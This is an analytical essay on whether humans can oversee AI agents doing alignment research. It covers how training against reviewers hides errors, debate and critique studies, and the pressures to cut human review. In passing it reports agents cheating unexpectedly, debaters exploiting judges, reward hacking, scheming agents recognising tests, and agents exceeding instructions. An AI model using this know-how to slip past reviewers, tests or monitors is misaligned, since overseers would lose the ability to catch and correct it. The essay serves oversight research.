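Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an agent's research mistakes may be harder to find than a person's. One is optimisation pressure. If developers train an agent on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, but nothing discourages the ones they miss.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers accept every correct one. If the reviewers catch 90% of the wrong results, they accept 900 correct results and 10 wrong ones, so 1.1% of the accepted results are wrong. Now suppose that training against the reviewers makes the errors more convincing, and the catch rate falls to 30%. The reviewers then accept 70 wrong results along with the 900 correct ones, so 7.2% are wrong. They also find only 30 errors instead of 90, which they could easily take as a sign that the agents have improved.

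The example assumes that training doesn't change the number of errors. If training removed the 90 errors that reviewers could see and left the other ten, the catch rate would fall to zero, but only 1% of the accepted results would be wrong. A falling catch rate is therefore bad news only if training turns visible mistakes into hidden ones. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen, though how worried we should be depends heavily on it.

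Reviewers can also catch far fewer than 90% of errors without any such training. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, reviewers of the 1,000 results would accept 810 correct ones and 56 wrong ones, so 6.5% of the accepted results would be wrong. They would reject 90 correct results to catch 44 wrong ones. This catch rate was at least measured, though judging a teaching video is very different from judging an alignment experiment.

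The other four reasons concern the kind and quantity of work that agents produce:

- Agents may make alien mistakes, which people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that someone is testing it. That is easy to fix once a reviewer sees it, but models can also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text.
- Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same errors, so a second agent's agreement may add very little.
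- Agents can produce far more research than people can. There are then more errors in total, less time to review each result, and more ways for results to depend on each other.
- A method for aligning superintelligent AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow, in which case they can't find the errors in it at all.

These reasons aren't equally well supported. Wen and colleagues' agents have already cheated in ways none of the researchers predicted, which is some evidence for alien mistakes. The point about arguments nobody can follow is more speculative. Mathematicians can partly get around the same problem with a proof checker such as Lean, but no similar program exists to check whether an honesty test measures honesty.

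### Why later work may not correct the errors

Physicists corrected their mistake about the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers correct mistakes less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. In alignment research, people could discover a mistake when an agent they have already deployed turns out to be misaligned.

Researchers can safely repeat an experiment on a weak model, so if a training method only seemed to work because of a lucky run, another team will probably find out. But some mistakes would show up only in a more capable agent. For example, a test for scheming might work on every model too weak to recognise it, then fail on the first one that does. Repeating the experiment on weak models would make researchers more confident in the test without revealing the problem.

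### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its next agent is safe, and ten papers each favour "safe" by 2 to 1. This means that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the ratios multiply:

odds that the agent is safe = 2¹⁰ to 1 = 1,024 to 1

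Suppose the odds that an agent is safe start out even, and ten papers each favor safety by 2 to 1. If the papers are independent, the chance that the agent is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rest on one shared assumption and are either all right or all wrong, they provide no more evidence than a single paper, and the chance is 33%. A reviewer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong in either case.

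Real evidence will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose the ten papers would be independent if their shared assumption were true. But there is a 10% chance that it's false, and then an unsafe agent would produce the same ten results as a safe one. The chance that the agent is unsafe is then about 9%. After a hundred such papers it is still about 9%, because none of them tests the assumption. An agent that can write a hundred papers in a week doesn't help much unless someone tells it to test the assumption.

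Ten papers might share an assumption, such as the persona selection model, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest as an example and which is Marks and colleagues' account of how assistants get their character. Papers can also be connected because the same model wrote them, the same people reviewed them, or everyone in the field uses the same methods. Some connections are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internals.

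Some connections between papers are harder for reviewers to catch, because papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are connected. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, knowing how one landed does not help predict how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of these three facts determine the third. A reviewer who compares papers two at a time could miss this kind of connection.

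Connections between papers can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that forecasters and safety engineers face similar problems and have tools that may help. One is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows how each piece of evidence affects the probability of the others. It works well for recording known connections, but it doesn't reveal shared assumptions that nobody has noticed.

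### Judging the work and judging how it was made

Carlsmith starts by distinguishing between judging an output and judging the process behind it. To check whether a physics textbook is accurate, someone can work through its claims or look into the authors' reputation and how the book was reviewed, and most people do some of both.

Suppose a suspect called Bob gives the police a detailed and consistent alibi. They believe him partly because few people could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a researcher reviewing a colleague's paper usually knows that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may not know this about an AI agent, so they have to check the paper itself more strictly.

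Researchers can learn about the process by studying how models behave. For example, they could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2, which people can still check. The result is evidence about difficulty 3, which they can't check. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of deception. They can also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, though the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this kind of monitoring relies on are weakening. Deliberate sabotage would make review harder still. Carlsmith notes that a process that catches an employee's innocent bugs might miss bugs the employee was trying to hide.

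### Carlsmith's case for hope

Some research is easy to judge because the only question is whether a number went up. Most science is harder to judge, since people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Scientists have still made a lot of progress and reached wide agreement. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which test ideas against evidence, and to formal methods such as mathematics.

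Much alignment research resembles ordinary science. For instance, researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that they misbehaved in other ways too. Anyone who doubts the explanation for this misbehavior can predict what a different dataset would do, and then try it. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, because they can examine every part of a model and run experiments as fast as their computers allow.

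Carlsmith worries more about *conceptual* research, meaning work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. Cotton-Barratt uses the term more broadly. Carlsmith's category includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people disagree persistently. In alignment, it includes overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe. It excludes relativity, though that was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

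The hopeful part of the analysis is that the first kind of research can improve the second. If agents can do reliable empirical work, they can run a huge number of experiments on methods of review. Carlsmith suggests several:

- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see what kind of AI help allows those people to find them.
- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
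- Have models that know nothing after a certain date forecast what happened next, and compare their forecasts with events.
- Simulate a simple civilisation, so that people can check forecasts and policy arguments about it by running the simulation forward.

Carlsmith doesn't claim this solves the problem. A large crowd of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however cleverly someone divided the task, and experts could be in the same position with superhuman research. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual work, because someone has to fit together many kinds of evidence, and that people may not get a second try if it contains a critical flaw.

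### Where the two analyses part

Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. reach different conclusions, but both think that assessing the safety of a system takes judgement that no experiment can replace, and want to test methods of review on problems with known answers. They disagree mainly about how far success in ordinary experiments will carry over to that judgement.

Carlsmith thinks interpreting an alignment experiment is much like interpreting one in biology, where people have a good record. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that biologists can eventually see whether the patient recovers. An alignment researcher can learn a great deal about how a small model behaves in a test and still have to guess how a more capable agent will behave outside the test.

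Carlsmith wants agents to do research as well as the best human experts, and then to do enough of it that people eventually reach the truth. But Bowkis and colleagues think the best experts' judgement is itself flawed on some of these tasks. If so, matching the experts isn't enough, and more work of the same kind could repeat the experts' errors.

They also differ in how hopeful they are about learning from easier problems. Suppose developers train an agent to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of flawed tests. To find out, someone must either judge the new tests, which is the original hard task, or understand generalisation well enough to predict the result. Carlsmith's ladder of physics problems provides some of that understanding, but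 applying it to the hardest problems still assumes that the pattern continues.

Carlsmith's argument is stronger for individual experiments, because other researchers can rerun them and test explanations of the results. Bowkis and colleagues are more convincing about overall safety assessments, and Carlsmith concedes much of what their argument there depends on. It is still unclear whether AI help can make people noticeably better at such assessments.

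### AI critiques

The simplest way an AI system can help is by looking for faults. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested this on 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They had three AI models review the papers, then split these reviews and the original human ones into individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms for whether they were correct, important and backed by enough evidence.

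GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on correctness, importance and supporting evidence combined, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. However, Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained almost nine. The models may have looked better partly because they had to leave out their weaker points.

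Two AI reviews of a paper also overlapped much more than two human reviews did (21% versus 3%), even though the three models came from different companies. An editor who replaced three human reviewers with three AI models would get a narrower range of views. The models also shared weaknesses that people didn't have, such as losing track of material in long papers, knowing too little about a subfield's methods, and overstating minor issues. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should work alongside people and not replace them.

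The experiment measured the quality of reviewers' criticisms. It couldn't count errors that everyone missed, which are the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

A shared AI critique can also make human reviewers' ratings more alike. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had worked without it, had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to show much, but the effect is plausible. The original reviewer who gave a 3 may have seen a serious flaw or may have been too harsh. An editor would want to know about the disagreement in either case, which is another reason to collect reviewers' own ratings before they see a critique.

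Better tools can help people check AI output without judging it for them. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual interface for reviewing large numbers of AI-generated explanations. In a short controlled study, people found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool. This is useful for tasks like checking thousands of graded transcripts, where a person could recognise each error but would never read every transcript.

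### Debate before a human judge

A critic can be wrong, and a reviewer may be unable to tell. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to deal with this. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side should tend to win even when the judge knows much less than the debaters.

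Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that reading short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with debaters who could see a text hidden from the judge, and Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger debaters helped weaker judges in the same situation. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) objects that other oversight research used tasks such as school mathematics problems, which are probably unlike the difficult problems that people will need help with.

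Carro and colleagues ran a larger test with 507 human judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote one true and one false statement for each question. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Some judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in the rest.

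| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and decided alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate and voted, with confident judges counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Read a debate and then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |

The gains from debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The group discussion added nothing, because those judges were already 63.0% correct after the debate. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from answers that people had given individually, so the voting results are less direct evidence than a trial in which groups actually voted.

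This is one of the more encouraging results for human review, since people with false beliefs often corrected them. But being right 57.6% of the time isn't much better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Confidence helped to identify the better verdicts, as 74% of judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right, compared with 61% of all the judges in that comparison. A laboratory could act on the confident verdicts and investigate the others further, although this would leave it with more work on the hardest questions.

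Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models is less promising. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. Panels of AI judges were also prone to conformity. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold a false general belief and others a true one, then let them discuss the question. The results fairly directly support the worry that many copies of one model make a poor panel. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time, and judges in a mistaken minority adopted it 27.8% of the time.

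It is also unclear how well debate will work with more capable systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested four ways for a weaker model to oversee a stronger one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate succeeded most often of the four at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen model got stronger. Developers can also use debates to train models. Carro and colleagues mention one experiment in which this reduced reward hacking and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

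### When the reviewer already knows the model's answer

Unlike a debate judge, who ideally doesn't know which answer the AI system favours, a person who reviews an agent's research has already read its conclusion and probably believes that the agent is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple kinds of help in this more realistic situation, using OpenAI models from 2023.

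In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a model that they knew was right most of the time, and that was right on three questions out of four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. This group was not significantly more accurate overall, but it did better on the questions where the model was wrong. That could be useful for safety work, where the purpose of the review is to catch the model's errors. But this comparison wasn't planned in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

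The second study gave people much more time. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, and for each one they saw GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list might suggest finding out the exact meaning of each verb. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Experts had confirmed that at least one question on each list for a wrong answer was likely to point in a useful direction, but often fewer than half of the questions were likely to do so.

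Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. This looks like the automation bias that doctors show, except that these people had spent 20 minutes looking for evidence.

A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more positive. People who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the success came from people simply answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

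The models in these studies are old, and a current one would probably write better arguments and more useful questions. It would also write more convincing wrong answers, so it isn't obvious which way the results would change.

### Splitting up a judgement, and putting it back together

The list of smaller questions is a simple form of *decomposition*, which means dividing a judgement that is hard for people into easier parts. More ambitious versions divide the parts again, with AI help at each level, until a person can check every piece.

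Bowkis and colleagues point out that when an assessment is broken into parts, some of the parts still need judgement. Someone assessing whether an agent is scheming, for example, has to decide how relevant an experiment is if it used a different model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and experts may disagree. Breaking up the assessment is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

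Recombining the parts is the more serious difficulty. In the original version of debate, the debaters break a claim into a deductive argument. If every step is valid, so is the conclusion, and a judge can reject the whole argument by finding one bad step. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and the overall assessment can be wrong even if each probability is correct.

Suppose a company uses five tests for scheming, and reviewers establish that each test would miss a scheming agent 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, a scheming agent would pass all five tests one time in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the same 10% of scheming agents pass every test, perhaps because they can recognise when they are being tested, the rate is one in ten. Reviewers who wrongly assumed independence could therefore get every test's miss rate right and still underestimate the combined miss rate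 by a factor of 10,000.

A debater could point out that all five tests have the same weakness. This would be very useful, but the judge would then have to decide how much the tests overlap, which is another probability that depends on evidence from related studies. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't handle this problem satisfactorily. They propose measuring how well agents predict sets of connected events and developing methods that account for the connections.

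### Condensing many papers into a few

Another approach reduces the amount of evidence people have to combine. A company could ask an agent to pick the most important papers, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest *compactification*, in which an agent writes a few new papers that capture what the whole collection found. A separate agent reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. The better its predictions, the higher the score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

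People could then read everything an assessment relied on, and they could find a shared assumption more easily in three papers than in three hundred. But the score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones, not whether the old ones are true. If all three hundred papers rest on a false assumption, a perfect summary will rest on it too. An agent could score well without stating the assumption if the agent making the predictions also takes it for granted. Compactification is still only a proposal, so nobody knows how serious these problems would be.

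Bowkis and colleagues also propose a way to compare different kinds of AI assistance. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. Researchers could then replace the invented catch rates of 90% and 30% with measured ones, and see which kinds of error get past people who use critiques, debates or condensed papers. The test would have to include collections in which every paper is correct and only the combined conclusion is wrong, because a team that checks one paper at a time would miss that error.

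## Pressure to take people out of the work

Careful human review takes time, and it takes up a larger share of a project's schedule as AI agents do the rest of the work faster. An arrangement that keeps people in control today may therefore not last, even if everyone on the team still cares as much about control.

### How human steps limit the pace

One reader of the cyborgism proposal objected that it would hardly speed up research, because of *Amdahl's law*. Under this rule from computing, the steps that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up. Another reader gave the example that a hundred people can mix a cake very quickly, but it still has to bake. In research with AI models, the human steps limit the speed in the same way as the baking.

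If human steps take up a share *h* of the original time, and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

In a project of 50 working days, people might spend 10 days (20%) choosing the question, reading results and deciding what to do next. If agents did the other 40 days of work ten times as fast, the project would take 14 days, about 3.6 times the original pace. With infinitely fast agents, it would still take 10 days, or five times the original pace. To go 20 times as fast, even with such agents, the team would have to cut the human steps from 10 days to 2.5.

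| Human share of the original time | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 14-day version of the project, the human steps take 10 days. Halving that time would cut the total to 9 days, while even infinitely fast agents would cut it only to 10. A manager in a hurry will therefore look at the human steps first.

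The reader who raised the law would have been very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%. This guess isn't absurd. Even if the model writes instantly, the gain is at most 50% if the person's reading and choosing take two thirds of the original time, and someone who reads eight candidates for every paragraph may well spend that much. The other reader accepted that agents would eventually win, but thought it was still an open question how far people could get by steering.

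Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same size. A team with faster agents can instead use its ten days of human time on a much larger project, which computer scientists know as Gustafson's law. The team then doesn't have to remove anyone, but each hour of human attention covers far more work, so control can weaken even if people work as many hours as before.

### Review as the constraint at Anthropic

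Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes this pressure from inside a company. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. The number of lines still matters for human control, because someone has to read them.

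Human review of code has become a new bottleneck, which Anthropic calls a sign of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Its engineers had missed those bugs, which is a good reason to add the automated reviewer but a much weaker reason to drop human review, because Anthropic doesn't report how many bugs people caught that Claude would have missed.

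In engineering, people at Anthropic still set the goal but no longer need to specify how to reach it. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude also judged the results. When an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two or three days.

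People who work this way can lose track of what they are doing. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That's only one person's remark, but someone in this position may still set the goals and yet be unable to notice a wrong result.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, which Anthropic considers unlikely. AI might do most of the development while people continue to set research directions and judge results, which Anthropic thinks is probably where things are heading. Or AI systems might design and build their own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The pace of development would then be limited by computing power, and people would mostly try to oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab" run by the systems.

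The third future is closest to a full *hand-off*, in which people no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of the research. A company in the second future could also drift towards a hand-off. People would still officially judge the results, but they would have less time for each one and understand less about how the agents had reached it.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that OpenAI announced its goals for automating research in a livestream that October. The company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and later an AI that could carry out whole research projects by itself. According to The Information, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set a date of March 2028 for the more advanced system.

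OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company still aims to build the full researcher by March 2028 and expects it to work on alignment as well.

Agents already work more hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation. The median researcher's use of agents grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. By mid-August the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure measures running time and counts time spent on bad ideas the same as time spent on good ones, although Fortune (2026) described it as three days of research *output*.

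People still directed much of the work. Over the six months before the September report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. According to OpenAI, people still choose what the company researches and which findings it follows up, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying its systems.

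The intervention rate is hard to interpret because it falls both when agents need less correction and when people stop checking their work. A company that wants a fully automated researcher will be pleased to see it fall.

### How much work each person has to cover

Outside evidence on the pace comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It also reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most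 informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of human review as a bottleneck. Both could be true, because a company can get around slow reviewers by giving more of the reviewing to models. People worried about human control would expect a company to do this.

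Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour the doubling would imply. Better models come from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms account for the acceleration, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so discovering them two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour.

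Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply a growing share of the labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, though earlier surveys showed that such reports may be too high. If Cotra is roughly right, the amount of work behind each human decision will keep growing even if progress stops accelerating.

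### Training a model on the steering

By Amdahl's law, the person who steers limits how much faster the work can go, so a team has a reason to replace that person. The person's own choices could be used to train the replacement. If a researcher chooses among eight passages forty times in a Loom session, the log contains 40 × 7 = 280 comparisons in which the researcher preferred one passage to another in the same context. Developers already use comparisons like these to train models on human preferences. With enough of them, a model could learn to rank the eight passages, and a program could then run the session overnight without the researcher.

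Records from work with agents are useful in the same way, because each correction pairs a situation with a person's response. A tool designed to keep people steering could therefore produce the training data for a system that steers itself. NicholasKees and janus had feared that people would be tempted to build such a system.

Anthropic has already used recorded sessions to test models' research judgement. It took 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

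In those moments, the human choice had room for improvement. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If one choice in ten is poor, a model that always replaced the researcher would win 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24% of the time. Researchers would do better to ask for a second opinion when they feel stuck. Anthropic describes this as a test and doesn't mention training on the sessions, but records used to grade a model's next step could also help train it.

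A model trained this way would learn people's lapses along with their judgement. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, so a model that approved every request would almost always agree with them and never stop anything. The refusals are the valuable examples, but there are few of them to learn from. And if a researcher later changes their mind about what makes a good test for deception, the model will keep applying the old view until someone notices.

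### Cyborg periods

The advantage of teaming people with AI may be temporary. Kulveit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cyborg Periods* that AI will overtake people at different times in different fields, often in three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, the two have different strengths, and a team beats either alone. In the AI period, people contribute almost nothing or make the result worse. Some fields may never reach the last stage, and others may skip the middle one.

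A commenter on the post suggested distinguishing the periods by how best to spend a budget of, say, $1,000. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, some should go to people and some to AI, even if either became ten times as expensive. In the AI period, moving a single dollar from AI to people would make the result worse. The definition is useful because a team could in principle test it, though it measures only performance.

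Kulveit and colleagues put chess in its AI period. Another commenter doubted this, citing a claim that people with engines still beat engines alone at correspondence chess, where players have a long time per move. Someone else argued that such a team can't be worse than its engine, because the person can always play the move it recommends. But the person improves on the engine only by knowing when to overrule it. Someone replied that the evidence for the claim included a 2016 interview, and guessed that more hardware could now replace whatever the person contributes. If so, the budget test would put chess in the AI period. Nobody in the exchange had a clean measurement, and the growing number of draws leaves little room for a person to make a difference.

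Programming is harder to place. Kulveit and colleagues put it in the cyborg period in 2023, and OpenAI's intervention figures suggest that longer research tasks are still in that period. But many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code at the company, and Anthropic expects it to be better within a year. Writing code may be close to its AI period, while deciding what to build is still far from it and reviewing code is somewhere in between. *The Final Bottleneck* describes the resulting choice for software projects, which can either limit contributions, as one project does by automatically closing those from people it doesn't already trust, or have the machine review the code as it writes it.

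In 2023 Kulveit and colleagues listed alignment research under the human period. Parts of it have since moved out of that period, given how well automated researchers now do on problems with a fixed score. They think the order of these changes matters, and that automating alignment research faster than AI research in general is one way to reduce the danger. They also expect many key decisions about deploying AI to fall within cyborg periods, when people have more power and a better idea of what advanced AI will look like. This is a forecast, but it's a good reason to practise working in human-AI teams before they are needed.

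Chess is a poor guide in one respect, because its rules fix what counts as winning. A chess team that loses its human loses only skill, but an alignment team also loses someone who can say that the score no longer measures what they wanted. The commenter who proposed the budget test noticed this problem, and wasn't sure whether a field belongs in the cyborg or the AI period if people contribute only their preferences and feedback.

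### Keeping review without the delay

Under Amdahl's law, a step limits the speedup only if other work has to wait for it. Suppose that eight of the ten human days in the 50-day project go to reviews that can run alongside the experiments. The agents then wait for only two days, and the experiments finish in six, which is 8.3 times the original pace. No review is cut, but the reviewing still takes eight days. One person doing all the human steps would need ten days, so the team has to add reviewers or hold back its conclusions until the review is complete.

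Delayed review also works only when people can undo what happened in the meantime. If an agent has already used a flawed result to change a deployed system, the review comes too late. Parallel review suits experiments in a closed environment fairly well, but deployment and changes to the safeguards should wait until a person has reviewed them.

A backlog can also undermine human review. If agents produce 40 results a week and reviewers can check 30, after twelve weeks 120 results are waiting, which is four weeks of reading. The team must then slow the agents, hire reviewers or lower its standards. Lowering standards is the only option that doesn't delay the research or add expense in the short run.

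### Keeping people at the decisive points

Another reply is to have people make only the most important decisions. OpenAI's list of human decisions and Anthropic's second future both fit this approach. It can ease the limit that Amdahl's law puts on speedup, because choosing a metric or refusing to release a model may take very little of a project's time. People may also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a long series of permission requests.

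Reviewers can't easily tell beforehand which decisions will be decisive. The choice of benchmark is an obvious candidate, but an agent may also settle something important while cleaning data. For example, it might drop every transcript in which a model's answer was ambiguous, when those were the answers that showed evasion. A person who sees only the final table would have no reason to ask about the missing transcripts. Random checks of the ordinary steps would help, and would also show reviewers whether they have chosen the right points to review.

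### Slowing development

Competition makes all of these safeguards harder to keep. A laboratory that limits itself to five times the old pace may fall behind one that cuts human steps and reaches twenty times. If every leading laboratory accepted the slower pace, none would have to drop its reviewers to keep up.

Fortune reports that Pachocki has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. It expects it would take part if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify. It would not rely on a pause by one company, because that would mostly change who is in front and might let the least cautious developers catch up. Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

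A partial slowdown may also move the work elsewhere. Laboratories disclosed in 2026 that some agents had exceeded their instructions, and OpenAI responded in part by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it further restricted its Astra model, and the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% in the following week. Growth in the use of other models offset about 85% of that decline, so overall training fell much less. The episode shows that a company can stop particular work quickly, which is part of human control, but that restricting one model does little to slow the company as a whole.

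Someone also has to decide when a limit applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July 2026 models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause would need agreement on what triggers it, what ends it and who judges. If developers judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds, the pressure to keep going also affects that judgement.

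### Whether a hand-off could be acceptable

One could also argue that people should eventually give up control of the research. If AI systems become better than any person at alignment research, a reviewer who overrules them may reject more good results than bad ones. Anthropic considers it possible that models will be aligned enough, and have enough research taste, to find solutions that people haven't found. They might also be wise enough to halt development if they can't find any. On this view, human control is valuable while people don't know whether to trust the systems, but permanent human review could make the research less safe.

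The argument depends on how the systems earn that trust. A long record of good work is only limited evidence. If an agent completes 300 independent projects without a serious failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 projects a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly a hundred serious failures annually. The calculation also holds only if people would have recognised a failure among the first 300 projects and later projects resemble them. Neither is safe to assume when the agents are designing more capable successors.

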